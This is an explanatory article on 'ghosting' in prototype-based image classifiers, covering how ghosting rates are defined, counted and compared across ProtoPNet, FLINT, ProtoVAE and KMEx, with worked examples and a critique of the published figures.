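# Ghosting in prototype networks: learned prototypes that no training example activates

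## How prototype networks work and what ghosting is

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by comparing it with learned reference vectors, called prototypes, and shows those prototypes to the user as the reason for its answer. Each prototype stands for a typical case of a class, such as the head of one species of woodpecker. The design belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to give people useful explanations of a model's answers. Most work in that branch is post-hoc, meaning that it fits an explanation to an ordinary model after training, with no guarantee that the explanation matches what the model computed. Prototype networks are called self-explainable because they compute their predictions from the same prototypes they show, so the explanation should match the computation.

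Ghosting is a fault in which some of the prototypes shown to users are never the closest match to any training example. A user who sees fifty prototypes will assume that the model needs all fifty, even if only forty are ever the closest match to a training image.

### From a photograph to an explanation

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) divides a prototype network for images into four parts: an encoder, a set of prototypes, a similarity measure and a final layer. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues train it to tell 200 bird species apart and follow a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker through it.

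The first part of ProtoPNet is the encoder, which consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image network with two small layers added. It turns the photograph, which is 224 by 224 pixels, into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. The vectors an encoder produces from its input are called embeddings. Each of the 49 embeddings corresponds to one region of the image and is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.

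The prototypes are vectors of the same length, in the same space. Chen and colleagues give each species ten prototypes, 2,000 in all, and training adjusts them along with the encoder's weights. One of the woodpecker's prototypes represents the head and another the wing, although nobody labelled heads or wings in the training data.

Next comes the similarity measure. For each prototype the network takes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 embeddings and converts it into a score:

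s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is highest when the prototype and embedding coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. At d² = 1 it is about 0.7. The network keeps the largest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly the prototype's part appears anywhere in the photograph. The woodpecker's head scores 6.499 against the head prototype, and its wing scores 4.392 against the wing prototype. If we ignore ε, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125. Because the score always falls as distance increases, the embedding most similar to a prototype is also the closest to it.

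ProtoPNet's final layer is linear. For each species, it multiplies each of the 2,000 prototype scores by a learned weight and adds up the results, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. At the start of training, the weight is 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues did not want the model to identify a bird as one species on the grounds that it doesn't resemble another.

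The user sees a list of matches between parts of the photograph and parts of training photographs, such as two similar heads or wings. Each match adds points to a total score, and a heat map over the photograph marks where each match lies.

*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 14 prototype models, nine of which end in a linear layer like this one. For ghosting, the main alternative is the nearest-prototype classifier, which the paper describes as "winner-takes-all". It gives the image the class of its most similar prototype and ignores the others, so one comparison is the whole explanation. A prototype that is never the closest to a training image therefore has no effect on any training prediction, whereas with a linear layer its score still enters the sum, multiplied by its learned weight.

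With either kind of layer, an input's activated prototype is the one the model measures as most similar to it. Chen and colleagues use "activate" differently, so that a photograph can activate many prototypes to varying degrees. For ghosting, only the most similar prototype counts as activated.

### Projection, and what a prototype stands for

A prototype is learned as a list of numbers, which a person cannot view as an image. ProtoPNet therefore uses projection, a training step that replaces each prototype with the nearest embedding of a patch from a training image of its class. The network can then show that patch. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, call this step crucial to the model's claim to be interpretable, and the claim would be hard to defend without it. Projection is the second of three training stages. The first trains the encoder and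 prototypes while the final layer stays fixed, and the third trains only the final layer. The cycle can be repeated.

Moving the prototypes could spoil the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage: if projection moves the prototypes only a little, and some simplifying conditions hold, the total for the right class falls by at most

Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the total for any wrong class rises by at most the same amount. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. A prediction is therefore safe if the right class leads by at least 2Δ. With ten prototypes per class this means a lead of about 14, more than twice the woodpecker's best single score, so the guarantee is not worth much in practice. The measured accuracies are more reassuring. Across six encoders, ProtoPNet was never more than 3.5 percentage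 points behind an ordinary network built on the same encoder, and with two of them it was ahead.

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) got a much worse result in *ProtoVAE*. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their version of ProtoPNet reached 67.8% accuracy, against 83.9% for an ordinary network. They attributed the gap to projection, arguing that few training images are good enough to represent a class. But in the group's 2023 comparison, which used a larger encoder pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoPNet still projected its prototypes and came within a point of the ordinary network (84.9% against 85.6%). Projection alone can hardly explain the earlier gap.

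A prototype can stand for part of an image, as in the bird classifier, or for a whole image, as in an earlier network by Oscar Li and co-authors. Chen and colleagues present image parts as an improvement because different regions of a photograph can then match different prototypes. Most later designs kept the parts, but the research on ghosting went back to whole images. For their 2023 comparison, Gautam and colleagues averaged ProtoPNet's grid into a single vector, so that each image has one embedding and one activated prototype. Anyone who checks a network with image-part prototypes has an extra decision to make, because each of the 49 regions has its own closest prototype and a single photograph can therefore have several.

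Projection does not always prevent ghosting. It places a whole-image prototype exactly on the embedding of one training image, so that image should activate it unless a second prototype has landed on the same spot or further training has since shifted the embeddings.

### Four designs

Four models recur in the literature on ghosting. ProtoPNet is the first, and the other three depart from it in different places.

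*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) introduces FLINT, which trains two networks together. The predictor is an ordinary classifier. The interpreter reads the predictor's hidden layers and computes "attributes" from them, 25 for handwritten digits and 36 for CIFAR-10, and a linear layer turns the attributes into a class. The paper does not mention prototypes, but Gautam and colleagues treat the weight vectors behind the attributes as prototypes. Similarity is then the dot product of a prototype and the vector it is compared with, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is large when the vectors point the same way, and it grows with their length, so the most similar prototype need not be the closest one.

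FLINT's predictor and interpreter gave the same answer for 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images. The predictor does not base its answers on the attributes, so Gautam and colleagues, in the ProtoVAE paper, do not count it as self-explainable and compare their own model with the interpreter, FLINT-g. Figures for "FLINT" in the later work on ghosting also refer to the interpreter.

ProtoVAE does not use projection. It is built on a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder maps each image to a distribution of possible embeddings and a decoder learns to rebuild the image from a point sampled from that distribution. The prototypes are free parameters, and the decoder turns them into images. Because no projection step ties them to the data, they need not resemble any particular training image, which gives the model more room to capture what is general about a class. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that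 some prototypes may end up far from the training data and decode into poor images, and they chose a variational autoencoder partly because it handles such points better than a plain autoencoder. A prototype in a part of the embedding space with no training examples is an out-of-distribution prototype, and it is an obvious candidate for ghosting.

KMEx, the "k-means explainer" proposed in the 2023 paper, starts with a trained classifier and leaves its encoder unchanged. It runs k-means on the embeddings of each class, uses the cluster centres as prototypes, and replaces the final layer with a nearest-prototype classifier.

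| Design | Similarity | Final layer | Origin of the prototypes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Distance | Linear | Training, then projection | The training patch or image behind the prototype |
| FLINT | Dot product | Linear | Weights of the interpreter network | Training images with the highest scores, and synthetic images that exaggerate the pattern |
| ProtoVAE | Distance | Linear | Free parameters, adjusted in training | A picture from the decoder |
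| KMEx | Distance | Nearest-prototype | k-means centres, class by class | The nearest training image |

ProtoPNet, FLINT and ProtoVAE also train with loss terms meant to keep the prototypes or attributes from all representing the same thing. In ProtoVAE, a diversity loss pushes the prototypes of a class to point in directions perpendicular to one another from their common centre. None of these terms directly requires every prototype to be the closest match for some training image.

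### Ghosting

In a network with whole-image prototypes, one can find ghosted prototypes by passing every training image through the encoder and counting how often each prototype scores highest. A prototype with a count of zero is ghosted. If a network has ten classes with five prototypes each, and ten of the fifty prototypes have a count of zero, its ghosting rate is 0.2.

A prototype is ghosted if it is never the highest-scoring prototype for any training image, even if its own scores are high. Suppose two prototypes of the same class lie close together, and one is always slightly nearer to the images around them. The other is ghosted, even though it may score well on hundreds of images. Scoring highest on just one odd photograph is enough to keep a prototype from being ghosted.

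Prototypes are matched to images by the model's own measure of similarity, which may not agree with a person's judgment. Hoffmann and colleagues changed bird photographs by amounts too small to see and got ProtoPNet to match a prototype of a head to the bird's stomach with a very high score, while the classifications stayed correct. In a second experiment, they trained on photographs in which the images of half the species were heavily JPEG-compressed. Test images of those species then became much less similar to their prototypes when the network received the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to a person. So nobody can spot a ghosted prototype just by looking at it, because it may be a perfectly good picture of a bird.

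Srishti Gautam, Ahcene Boubekki, Marina Höhne and Michael Kampffmeyer introduced the term "ghosting" in the KMEx preprint of December 2023, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2024. Their claim to expose the problem "for the first time" is true of the name and of the measurements on image classifiers. However, Hong, Baek and Wang had already reported prototypes in a text classifier that no sentence in their validation data activated, in a revised version of *Interpretable Sequence Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (2020).

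What the 2023 paper added was a reason to regard such prototypes as a defect. It judges models by three properties, which Gautam and colleagues had defined in the ProtoVAE paper a year earlier:

- **Transparency.** The model makes its prediction only from concepts and operations that a person can follow. The 2022 definition has two conditions: the model must use its concepts for the task without the help of a complex black box, and it must be possible to display the concepts as inputs, for instance as images.
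- **Diversity.** The concepts carry information that does not overlap in the embedding space.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model is as accurate as the nearest ordinary network, similar inputs get similar explanations, and the explanations reflect what the input features really contributed.

Researchers had mostly taken the first property, transparency, for granted. According to Gautam and colleagues, they inferred it from the architecture and at best confirmed it by looking at pictures of the prototypes. The ProtoVAE paper credits ProtoPNet with transparency on such grounds, and the later paper finds ghosted prototypes in both models. An unused prototype threatens transparency because it appears in the explanation as a concept the model needs, even though it is not the closest match for any training example.

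## How to count ghosted prototypes

Gautam and colleagues turn ghosting into a number between 0 and 1, the ghosting rate. Equation 1 of their published paper defines it as

D = 1 − (1 / KL) · Σₖ Σₗ ⟦ ∃ i : argmax₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ s(zᵢ, pᵤᵥ) = (k, l) ⟧

The symbols mean the following:

- K is the number of classes and L the number of prototypes per class, so the model has KL prototypes in all.
- pₖₗ is prototype number l of class k. The letters u and v run over the same classes and prototype numbers during the search for the best match.
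- i is the number of a training example, from 1 to N, and zᵢ is that example's embedding.
- s is the model's own similarity measure.
- argmax picks out the pair (u, v) with the highest similarity, which identifies the prototype that example i activates.
- ∃ i means "there is at least one i for which".
- The double brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false.

The double sum counts the prototypes that at least one training example activates. Dividing by KL gives their share of all prototypes, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share of ghosted prototypes. If the classes have different numbers of prototypes, the total number of prototypes replaces KL.

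In practice the calculation has four steps:

1. Pass every training example through the trained encoder and store the embeddings.
2. Compare each embedding with every prototype and record which prototype is the most similar.
3. List the prototypes that never appear in the record. These are the ghosted ones.
4. Divide their number by the total number of prototypes.

Step 2 takes three million comparisons of short vectors for a model with 50 prototypes and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Running the encoder takes most of the computation.

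Random image augmentation and dropout should both be off during the count, because the count needs each training example to have a fixed embedding. Gautam and colleagues, for example, randomly flip and crop the photographs in three of their seven datasets during training, so the same photograph has a different embedding each time the network processes it.

The other setting is the similarity score. Only the ranking of the prototypes matters, so any score that falls as distance grows should give the same result. For example, *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) uses exp(−d²) in its version of KMEx and notes that it is equivalent to the original. In 32-bit arithmetic, though, exp(−d²) rounds to zero once d² passes about 100, and prototypes at quite different distances then appear to tie. It is safer to rank the distances themselves.

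### A worked example

A two-dimensional example is enough to show how the count works, although real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Class A has prototypes A1 at (0, 0), A2 at (3, 0) and A3 at (0, 6), and class B has B1 at (4, 0), B2 at (6, 0) and B3 at (9, 9). Each class has three training points, and similarity depends on distance.

| Training point | Class | Closest of all six prototypes | Closest prototype of its own class |
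|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.2) | A | A1, at 1.2 | A1, at 1.2 |
| (1, 0) | A | A1, at 1.0 | A1, at 1.0 |
| (3.6, 0) | A | B1, at 0.4 | A2, at 0.6 |
| (4, 1) | B | B1, at 1.0 | B1, at 1.0 |
| (6, 0) | B | B2, at 0 | B2, at 0 |
| (5.5, 0.5) | B | B2, at 0.7 | B2, at 0.7 |

When all six prototypes compete, as Equation 1 requires, only A1, B1 and B2 appear in the third column. A2, A3 and B3 are ghosted, and the rate is 3/6 = 0.50.

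A3 and B3 are far from all the data points, but A2 is among them. A2 is the second-closest prototype for four of the six points and the closest for none. If we counted the two closest prototypes for each point as activated, A2 would no longer be ghosted and the rate would fall to 0.33.

Some published measures are generous in this way. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) bases its measures of prototype quality on the five most activated prototypes per image. It also reports the number of active prototypes, which it calls "Global Size". This number can be converted into a ghosting rate only if "active" means ranked first for at least one training example.

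### Competing across classes or within one

Gautam and colleagues define ghosting less clearly in words than in their equation. They describe ghosted prototypes as "never activated by any training data point of their class" and then as never the most similar to any training data. "Of their class" could mean that each training point is compared only with prototypes of its own class. On that reading, the point (3.6, 0) activates A2, so only A3 and B3 are ghosted and the rate falls to 2/6 = 0.33.

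This within-class count can differ from the all-class count of Equation 1 only if some training point, such as (3.6, 0), is closest to a prototype of the wrong class. A nearest-prototype classifier misclassifies any such point, so if it classifies its whole training set correctly, both counts give the same rate. With a linear final layer, the rates may differ even when every training point is classified correctly, because the layer adds up all the scores and may predict the right class even when a prototype of another class has the highest score.

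The within-class count isn't always lower, either. Without the point (4, 1), both counts give 0.50 but identify different prototypes as ghosted. The all-class count still identifies A2, A3 and B3. The within-class count identifies A3, B1 and B3, because no remaining point of class B activates B1 more strongly than B2. A stricter definition counts a prototype as ghosted unless some point of its own class activates it more strongly than all the others. This adds B1 to the all-class list, because the only point that activates B1 more strongly than all the others belongs to class A, and the rate rises to 4/6 = 0.67.

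The choice between the within-class and all-class counts affects how to interpret the result for KMEx, which places its prototypes by running k-means on each class separately. Gautam and colleagues found no ghosting in KMEx and thought this unsurprising, because k-means is unlikely to leave a cluster empty when there are so few prototypes for so much data. That explains a rate of zero on the within-class count. On the all-class count, every point in a cluster could still be closer to a neighbouring class's prototypes than to its own cluster centre, so they could establish a rate of zero only by measuring it.

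A within-class count makes no sense for some newer models, because their prototypes have no class of their own. *ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues, 2026) models the embeddings as a mixture of Gaussian clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a prototype. It links prototypes to classes only after training, based on the weights of the final layer. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 prototypes that male and female animals share.

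The all-class count is the better default because it also works for these models and is the count the published equation defines. If the within-class count differs, both are worth reporting.

### What projection does to the count

Now apply projection to the six prototypes, so that each one moves to the nearest training point of its class.

| Prototype | Before | After | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
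| A1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| A2 | (3, 0) | (3.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| A3 | (0, 6) | (0, 1.2) | 4.8 |
| B1 | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | 1.0 |
| B2 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 |
| B3 | (9, 9) | (5.5, 0.5) | 9.2 |

Every training point now has a prototype on it, so all six prototypes are activated and the rate is 0 by either count. The training data has not changed, but projection has moved A3 and B3 onto training points from regions that had none.

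The same thing happens with any number of points. After projection, the distance between a prototype and the example it copies is zero, so a distance-based similarity is at its maximum. Another prototype can equal that score only if it is at the same point. So just after projection, a prototype can be ghosted only if it ties with another prototype there.

Prototypes at the same point are equally similar to every input, so they tie on every example. A program that settles ties by taking the first prototype on the list will give all of those examples to one of them and none to the rest. Just after projection, the ghosting rate is then

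rate = 1 − (number of distinct prototype positions / number of prototypes)

You can calculate this from the prototypes alone, without running the encoder. For instance, if B3 had started at (9, 0), the nearest class B point would have been (6, 0), where B2 already is. The six prototypes would then occupy five positions, so the rate would be 1 − 5/6 = 0.17.

The rule depends on three conditions. The first is that the encoder and prototypes have not changed since projection. ProtoPNet's last training stage meets this condition because it changes only the final layer, but further training of the encoder or the prototypes violates it. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which describes a similar network for detecting signs of epilepsy in brain recordings, notes that projection happens only a few times during training and that the prototypes move freely in between.

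The count must also include the examples used for projection. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) gives projection its own dataset, which usually consists of training images but doesn't have to. *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) saves time by projecting onto a random tenth of more than 120,000 training comments. A count over all the comments would include that tenth, but a count over a new random tenth could miss most of the comments used for projection.

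Finally, the similarity measure must reach its maximum only at distance zero. The dot product does not meet this requirement. If two prototypes are at the training points (1, 0) and (3, 0), the point (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the prototype at its own location and 3 with the other, so it activates the wrong one. Cosine similarity, which ProtoEEGNet uses for projection, also fails because it compares only directions. Both prototypes would score 1 on both points and tie despite being in different places.

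Gautam and colleagues found ghosting in ProtoPNet even though it uses projection. If the rule is right, either some prototypes landed on the same point or training continued after the last projection. Their paper gives some reason to suspect each. They describe ProtoPNet's prototypes for MNIST as lacking diversity, most visibly for the digits 1, 4, 5 and 7, and their settings specify projection every ten epochs in a 15-epoch run. If no extra projection followed the final epoch, the model could have drifted for five epochs.

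A rate of zero just after projection is therefore weak evidence that training put the prototypes in sensible places. A better check is to also count immediately before the last projection and record how far each prototype moves. In the example, the rate is 0.50 before projection and 0 after, and the moves of 4.8 and 9.2 identify A3 and B3 as the prototypes that were ghosted before projection.

The guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for projection also doesn't cover moves that long. For a correctly classified image, it requires a prototype of the right class to move less than about 41% of its distance from the nearest patch of that image. B3 started between 9.2 and 9.5 units from the three points of its class and moved 9.2 units, well over that limit.

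### Training, validation or test data

Equation 1 uses the training set, whereas Hong and colleagues used validation data for their text classifier. The choice matters because a smaller set gives rarely used prototypes fewer chances to appear. If a share q of all inputs activates a prototype, the probability that none of n randomly drawn examples does so is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The QuickDraw subset that Gautam and colleagues used has 8,000 training drawings and 2,000 test drawings. If one drawing in a thousand activates a prototype, the chance that no drawing in a sample activates it is about 0.03% for a sample of 8,000 and about 14% for a sample of 2,000. Some of the prototypes counted as ghosted on the test set may therefore be activated, but only rarely.

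The problem is worse for small datasets. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues rank their prototypes by how often each scores highest on evaluation images. Their test set has 240 photographs for 96 prototypes, an average of 2.5 per prototype. With so few, a prototype could easily have a count of zero by chance.

A test-set count is still useful as a second figure because it can reveal prototypes that only new inputs activate. In the worked example, no training point activates B3, but an input at (8, 7) would. A nearest-prototype classifier would assign that input to class B solely because of B3, yet B3 would still count as ghosted because the definition considers only training examples. If many test inputs activate a ghosted prototype, this suggests that the training and test sets differ in a way worth investigating.

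### Whole images or parts

For a network with image-part prototypes, such as the original ProtoPNet with its 49 patches per image, there are two reasonable ways to count.

ProtoPNet already takes each prototype's highest score over an image's 49 patches. A count by image credits the prototype with the highest of these scores. A count by patch credits the closest prototype for each of the 49 patches. One of Boubekki and Clemmensen's models assigns patches this way, stores the result as a table of zeros and ones, and predicts the class from how often each prototype appears.

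Ignoring ties, counting by patch never gives a higher ghosting rate than counting by image. A prototype that wins an image has the highest score of any prototype on any patch of that image, so it is also the closest prototype to the patch where it reached that score. But a prototype may be the closest to a few patches of sky in many photographs without ever winning a whole photograph.

The gap between counting by image and counting by patch could be large for the bird classifier. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for this task, and the dataset contains 11,788 photographs, including both training and test sets. That is fewer than six photographs per prototype, but almost 290 patches. Counting by image might make many prototypes appear ghosted only because each photograph can count toward just one.

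Projection also affects the two counts differently. The rule above holds for a count by patch, because each prototype sits exactly on one patch. In a count by image, two prototypes can tie without sharing a position. If projection places one prototype on a woodpecker's head and another on its wing in the same photograph, both are at distance zero from a patch of that photograph, so both reach the maximum score. One may lose the tie, and it is then ghosted unless it wins another photograph.

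It makes sense to choose the count that matches how the model calculates its predictions. The patch-based model of Boubekki and Clemmensen predicts from patch assignments, so the count by patch fits it. The choice is less obvious for ProtoPNet, because its final layer receives one score per prototype for each image but uses all of them, not only the highest. Reporting both rates would be sensible, and a rate for image parts means little unless readers know which count produced it.

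### Ties and repeated runs

Equation 1 has no rule for ties, because it assumes that each example has a single most similar prototype. Exact ties are rare before projection, but duplicates can be common after it. If B2 and B3 end up on the same point, crediting only the first prototype gives a rate of 0.17, and crediting both gives 0.

When two prototypes are identical, crediting only the first fits the purpose of the measure better than crediting both, since a user learns nothing from seeing the same training image a second time. But the choice of which copy to label as ghosted is arbitrary, so a list of ghosted prototypes should mark duplicates. If two prototypes differ only by rounding error, they may split the examples between them roughly at random, and neither will look ghosted. Checking the distances between prototypes before counting will catch both exact duplicates and near-duplicates.

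Training is random too, so the same design can produce different rates on different runs. Gautam and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over five runs, and some of their standard deviations are larger than the mean. Such a mean may not be close to the rate of any actual run. For example, if 2 of a network's 50 prototypes are ghosted in each of four runs and 47 in the fifth, the rates are 0.04 four times and 0.94 once, and the mean is 0.22. With only five runs, it is easy to list every rate.

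Someone who has to check a particular network should count the ghosted prototypes in that network rather than rely on the average for its design. Finding that a prototype is ghosted in one training run also doesn't show whether the prototype with the same number is ghosted in another, because prototype 7 may represent something quite different in each run.

### Prototypes used once and prototypes used often

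The double brackets in Equation 1 equal 1 whether one example activates the prototype or ten thousand do. The equation therefore contains no frequencies, although Gautam and colleagues introduce it as a measure based on "average activation frequencies".

An earlier version of the paper did print a formula with frequencies in it, and anyone who works from that version should know that it fails. With K now standing for the total number of prototypes, it was

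D = 1 − Σₖ (number of examples that activate prototype k) / (KN)

Each example activates exactly one prototype, so the counts add up to N and the sum is always 1/K. The formula therefore gives 1 − 1/K for every model (0.98 for 50 prototypes), however its prototypes are used. The rates in that version include many zeros, so they can't have come from the formula as printed. The published equation corrects the mistake by depending only on whether each prototype is activated at all.

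The frequencies are still useful, and step 2 of the procedure has already collected them. Let nⱼ be the number of training examples that activate prototype j, and let uⱼ = nⱼ / N be its share of the N examples. A usage histogram is a bar chart of these shares, sorted from largest to smallest. Ghosted prototypes appear in it as bars of height zero, next to any prototypes that very few examples activate.

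To summarise the histogram in one number, one can use its entropy:

H = −Σⱼ uⱼ log uⱼ

Prototypes with a share of zero add nothing to the sum. The entropy is zero if every example goes to one prototype and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of prototypes, if all prototypes have equal shares. Dividing by that maximum puts the result between 0 and 1. Gautam and colleagues scale entropy the same way in their diversity measure, but apply it to similarities between prototypes rather than to usage.

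With natural logarithms, exp(H) is easier to interpret. It is the number of equally used prototypes that would have the same entropy, or the effective number of prototypes. Here are three models with four prototypes and 100 training examples each:

| Examples per prototype | Ghosting rate | Entropy divided by its maximum | Effective number of prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
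| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 34, 33, 33, 0 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 3.0 |

The model in the second row has the same ghosting rate as the one in the first and a lower rate than the one in the third. Yet it relies on a single prototype for 97 out of 100 examples, while the third model regularly uses three. A user who saw all four of the second model's prototypes would get a poorer idea of how it sorts its data than a user who saw the third model's.

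Gautam and colleagues give enough figures to try this on real data. In a preliminary experiment with bird photographs, they ran a version of KMEx on image patches, with ten prototypes per species, and printed an "importance" beside each prototype. The ten values for the first species range from 2.52 to 21.77 and add to 100, so they appear to be the percentages of that species' patches that each prototype attracts. Their entropy is 2.13, or 93% of the maximum, which corresponds to 8.4 effective prototypes. The most used prototype attracts almost nine times as many patches as the least used, but none is close to being ghosted.

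Entropy can't replace the ghosting rate. The effective number of prototypes, which is computed from entropy, never exceeds the number of activated prototypes but can fall well below it, so a low value could mean that some prototypes are ghosted or only that some are rarely activated.

A rare prototype may still be good. If 1% of the birds in a dataset have unusual plumage, a prototype that represents them should attract about 1% of the photographs. A rule that drops every prototype with a share below 2% would remove it.

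Class sizes also affect the entropy. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues' gazelle training set has 817 photographs of females and 292 of males, so prototypes that specialise in males will match fewer images even if nothing is wrong with them. Where prototypes belong to classes, it is better to calculate the shares and entropy separately for each class, as in the bird figures.

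## Ghosting rates that have been published

The main published rates come from the paper in which Gautam and colleagues introduced the term. They trained ProtoPNet, FLINT, ProtoVAE and KMEx on seven image datasets and averaged each model's ghosting rate over five runs. Each model had 50 prototypes (5 per class) on the six datasets with ten classes and 40 (20 per class) on CelebA, where the task was to tell men's faces from women's.

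The table gives the mean rate and the standard deviation between runs.

| Dataset | Content | ProtoPNet | FLINT | ProtoVAE | KMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.610 ± 0.028 | 0.246 ± 0.148 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 0.580 ± 0.061 | 0.251 ± 0.258 | 0.012 ± 0.016 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 0.490 ± 0.055 | 0.060 ± 0.025 | 0.012 ± 0.010 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
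| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.165 ± 0.051 | 0.174 ± 0.066 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| STL-10 | Larger photographs | 0.221 ± 0.081 | 0.156 ± 0.070 | 0.642 ± 0.043 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| QuickDraw | Sketches of animals and food | 0.156 ± 0.046 | 0.230 ± 0.360 | 0.561 ± 0.074 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| CelebA | Faces | 0.695 ± 0.099 | 0.220 ± 0.365 | 0.335 ± 0.068 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

ProtoPNet had a ghosting rate of 0.610 on MNIST, or about 30 of its 50 prototypes, and about 28 of its 40 prototypes were ghosted on CelebA. ProtoVAE had no ghosted prototypes on CIFAR-10 but about 32 of 50 on STL-10, while FLINT had between 3 and 13 on every dataset. Only KMEx did well on every dataset. ProtoPNet had the highest rate on four datasets, ProtoVAE on two and FLINT on one, so the table is a poor guide to which design will perform best on new data.

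Excluding KMEx, the ghosting rate is above zero in 19 of the 21 combinations of dataset and model, and above one half in 5. Gautam and colleagues therefore overstate the general case when they write in their introduction that most of the prototypes in recent models might never be used.

Accuracy does not show how many prototypes are ghosted. On MNIST, ProtoPNet matched the 99.4% accuracy of an ordinary ResNet34 (the standard image network that served as its encoder), although three-fifths of its prototypes were ghosted. On SVHN, about half were ghosted, yet ProtoPNet reached 94.4% against the ResNet34's 92.6%. It trailed the ResNet34 most on STL-10, by 3.7 points, where its ghosting rate was only 22.1%.

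### How far to trust the averages

FLINT's ghosting rate varies so much between runs that on three datasets the standard deviation is larger than the mean. On CelebA, the five runs have a mean of 0.220 and a standard deviation of 0.365. Since rates can't be negative, at least one run must have a rate of 0.70 or more, and the other four can then average no more than 0.10. This means that at least 28 of the 40 prototypes were ghosted in one run, and an average of at most four in the other runs. Someone who trains FLINT once could get either result.

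Ten of the 18 figures for ProtoPNet, FLINT and ProtoVAE on the ten-class datasets also don't fit the setup the paper describes. With five runs of 50 prototypes each, the mean must be a multiple of 1/250, or 0.004, and these ten figures, including 0.610, are not. The three CelebA figures do fit five runs with 40 prototypes. The most likely explanation is that the ten-class figures come from more runs or more prototypes than the paper describes. With 20 prototypes per class, for example, any multiple of 0.001 would be possible. The rates may still be correct, but "30 of 50" is best read as a conversion of the rate, not an observed count.

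The numbers also changed between versions of the paper. ProtoVAE's rate on CelebA rose from 0.155 in an earlier version to 0.335 in the published one, and its rate on STL-10 fell from 0.760 to 0.642. The earlier figures for FLINT and ProtoVAE on Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, STL-10 and QuickDraw all pass the arithmetic test. In both versions, KMEx has no ghosting and ProtoVAE has a lot on some datasets and almost none on others, but differences of a few hundredths between models are not worth interpreting.

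### The effect of adding prototypes

Gautam and colleagues also trained the models on CelebA with different numbers of prototypes and plotted how many were ghosted. They report that the plot shows "clearly the depth of the issue" for FLINT and ProtoPNet. However, the number of ghosted prototypes can grow just because a model has more prototypes, without its design being any worse. If ProtoPNet's rate stayed at 0.695, doubling its prototypes from 40 to 80 would double the number of ghosted ones from about 28 to about 56. The number of activated prototypes is more informative because it shows whether the extra ones are used.

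Gautam and colleagues counted how many of the 40 labelled attributes in the CelebA photographs each model's prototypes covered, using the nearest training image to represent each prototype. ProtoPNet covered 32 attributes with 12 prototypes, and adding more prototypes did not increase the number. With KMEx, the number kept rising as they added prototypes. The count includes ghosted prototypes, so it doesn't show how much of ProtoPNet's plateau is due to ghosting.

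KMEx prototypes can be ghosted too. In an appendix, Gautam and colleagues report that KMEx became less transparent on STL-10 as they gave it more prototypes per class. They measure transparency by the ghosting rate, so some prototypes must have been ghosted. They attribute the loss of transparency to redundancy among the prototypes. STL-10 has only 500 training images per class, the fewest of the seven datasets, so ghosting would be most expected there. The ghosted prototypes had probably lost all their images to prototypes of other classes.

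Anyone who chooses KMEx to avoid ghosting should therefore still count, particularly with a small dataset or a large number of prototypes.

### Whether ProtoVAE's constraints protect it

ProtoVAE had low ghosting rates on four datasets, which led Gautam and colleagues to suggest that models "with geometrical constraints are more robust to ghosting". They mainly mean the diversity loss, which pushes prototypes of the same class in perpendicular directions.

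The text supports this by stating that ProtoVAE ghosts no prototypes on three of the seven datasets. The published table shows zero on only two, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.012 on both Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. The earlier version's table has three zeros, so the sentence probably describes those results. The error is minor because 0.012 is less than one prototype in 50.

A more serious objection is that ProtoVAE's encoder varied by dataset. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, it used the small encoders from the original ProtoVAE paper, because it failed to converge on some datasets with a larger one. On STL-10, QuickDraw and CelebA, it used a ResNet34. Its ghosting rates were 0.012 or less on the first four datasets and 0.335 or more on the other three. Because the encoder and the dataset changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

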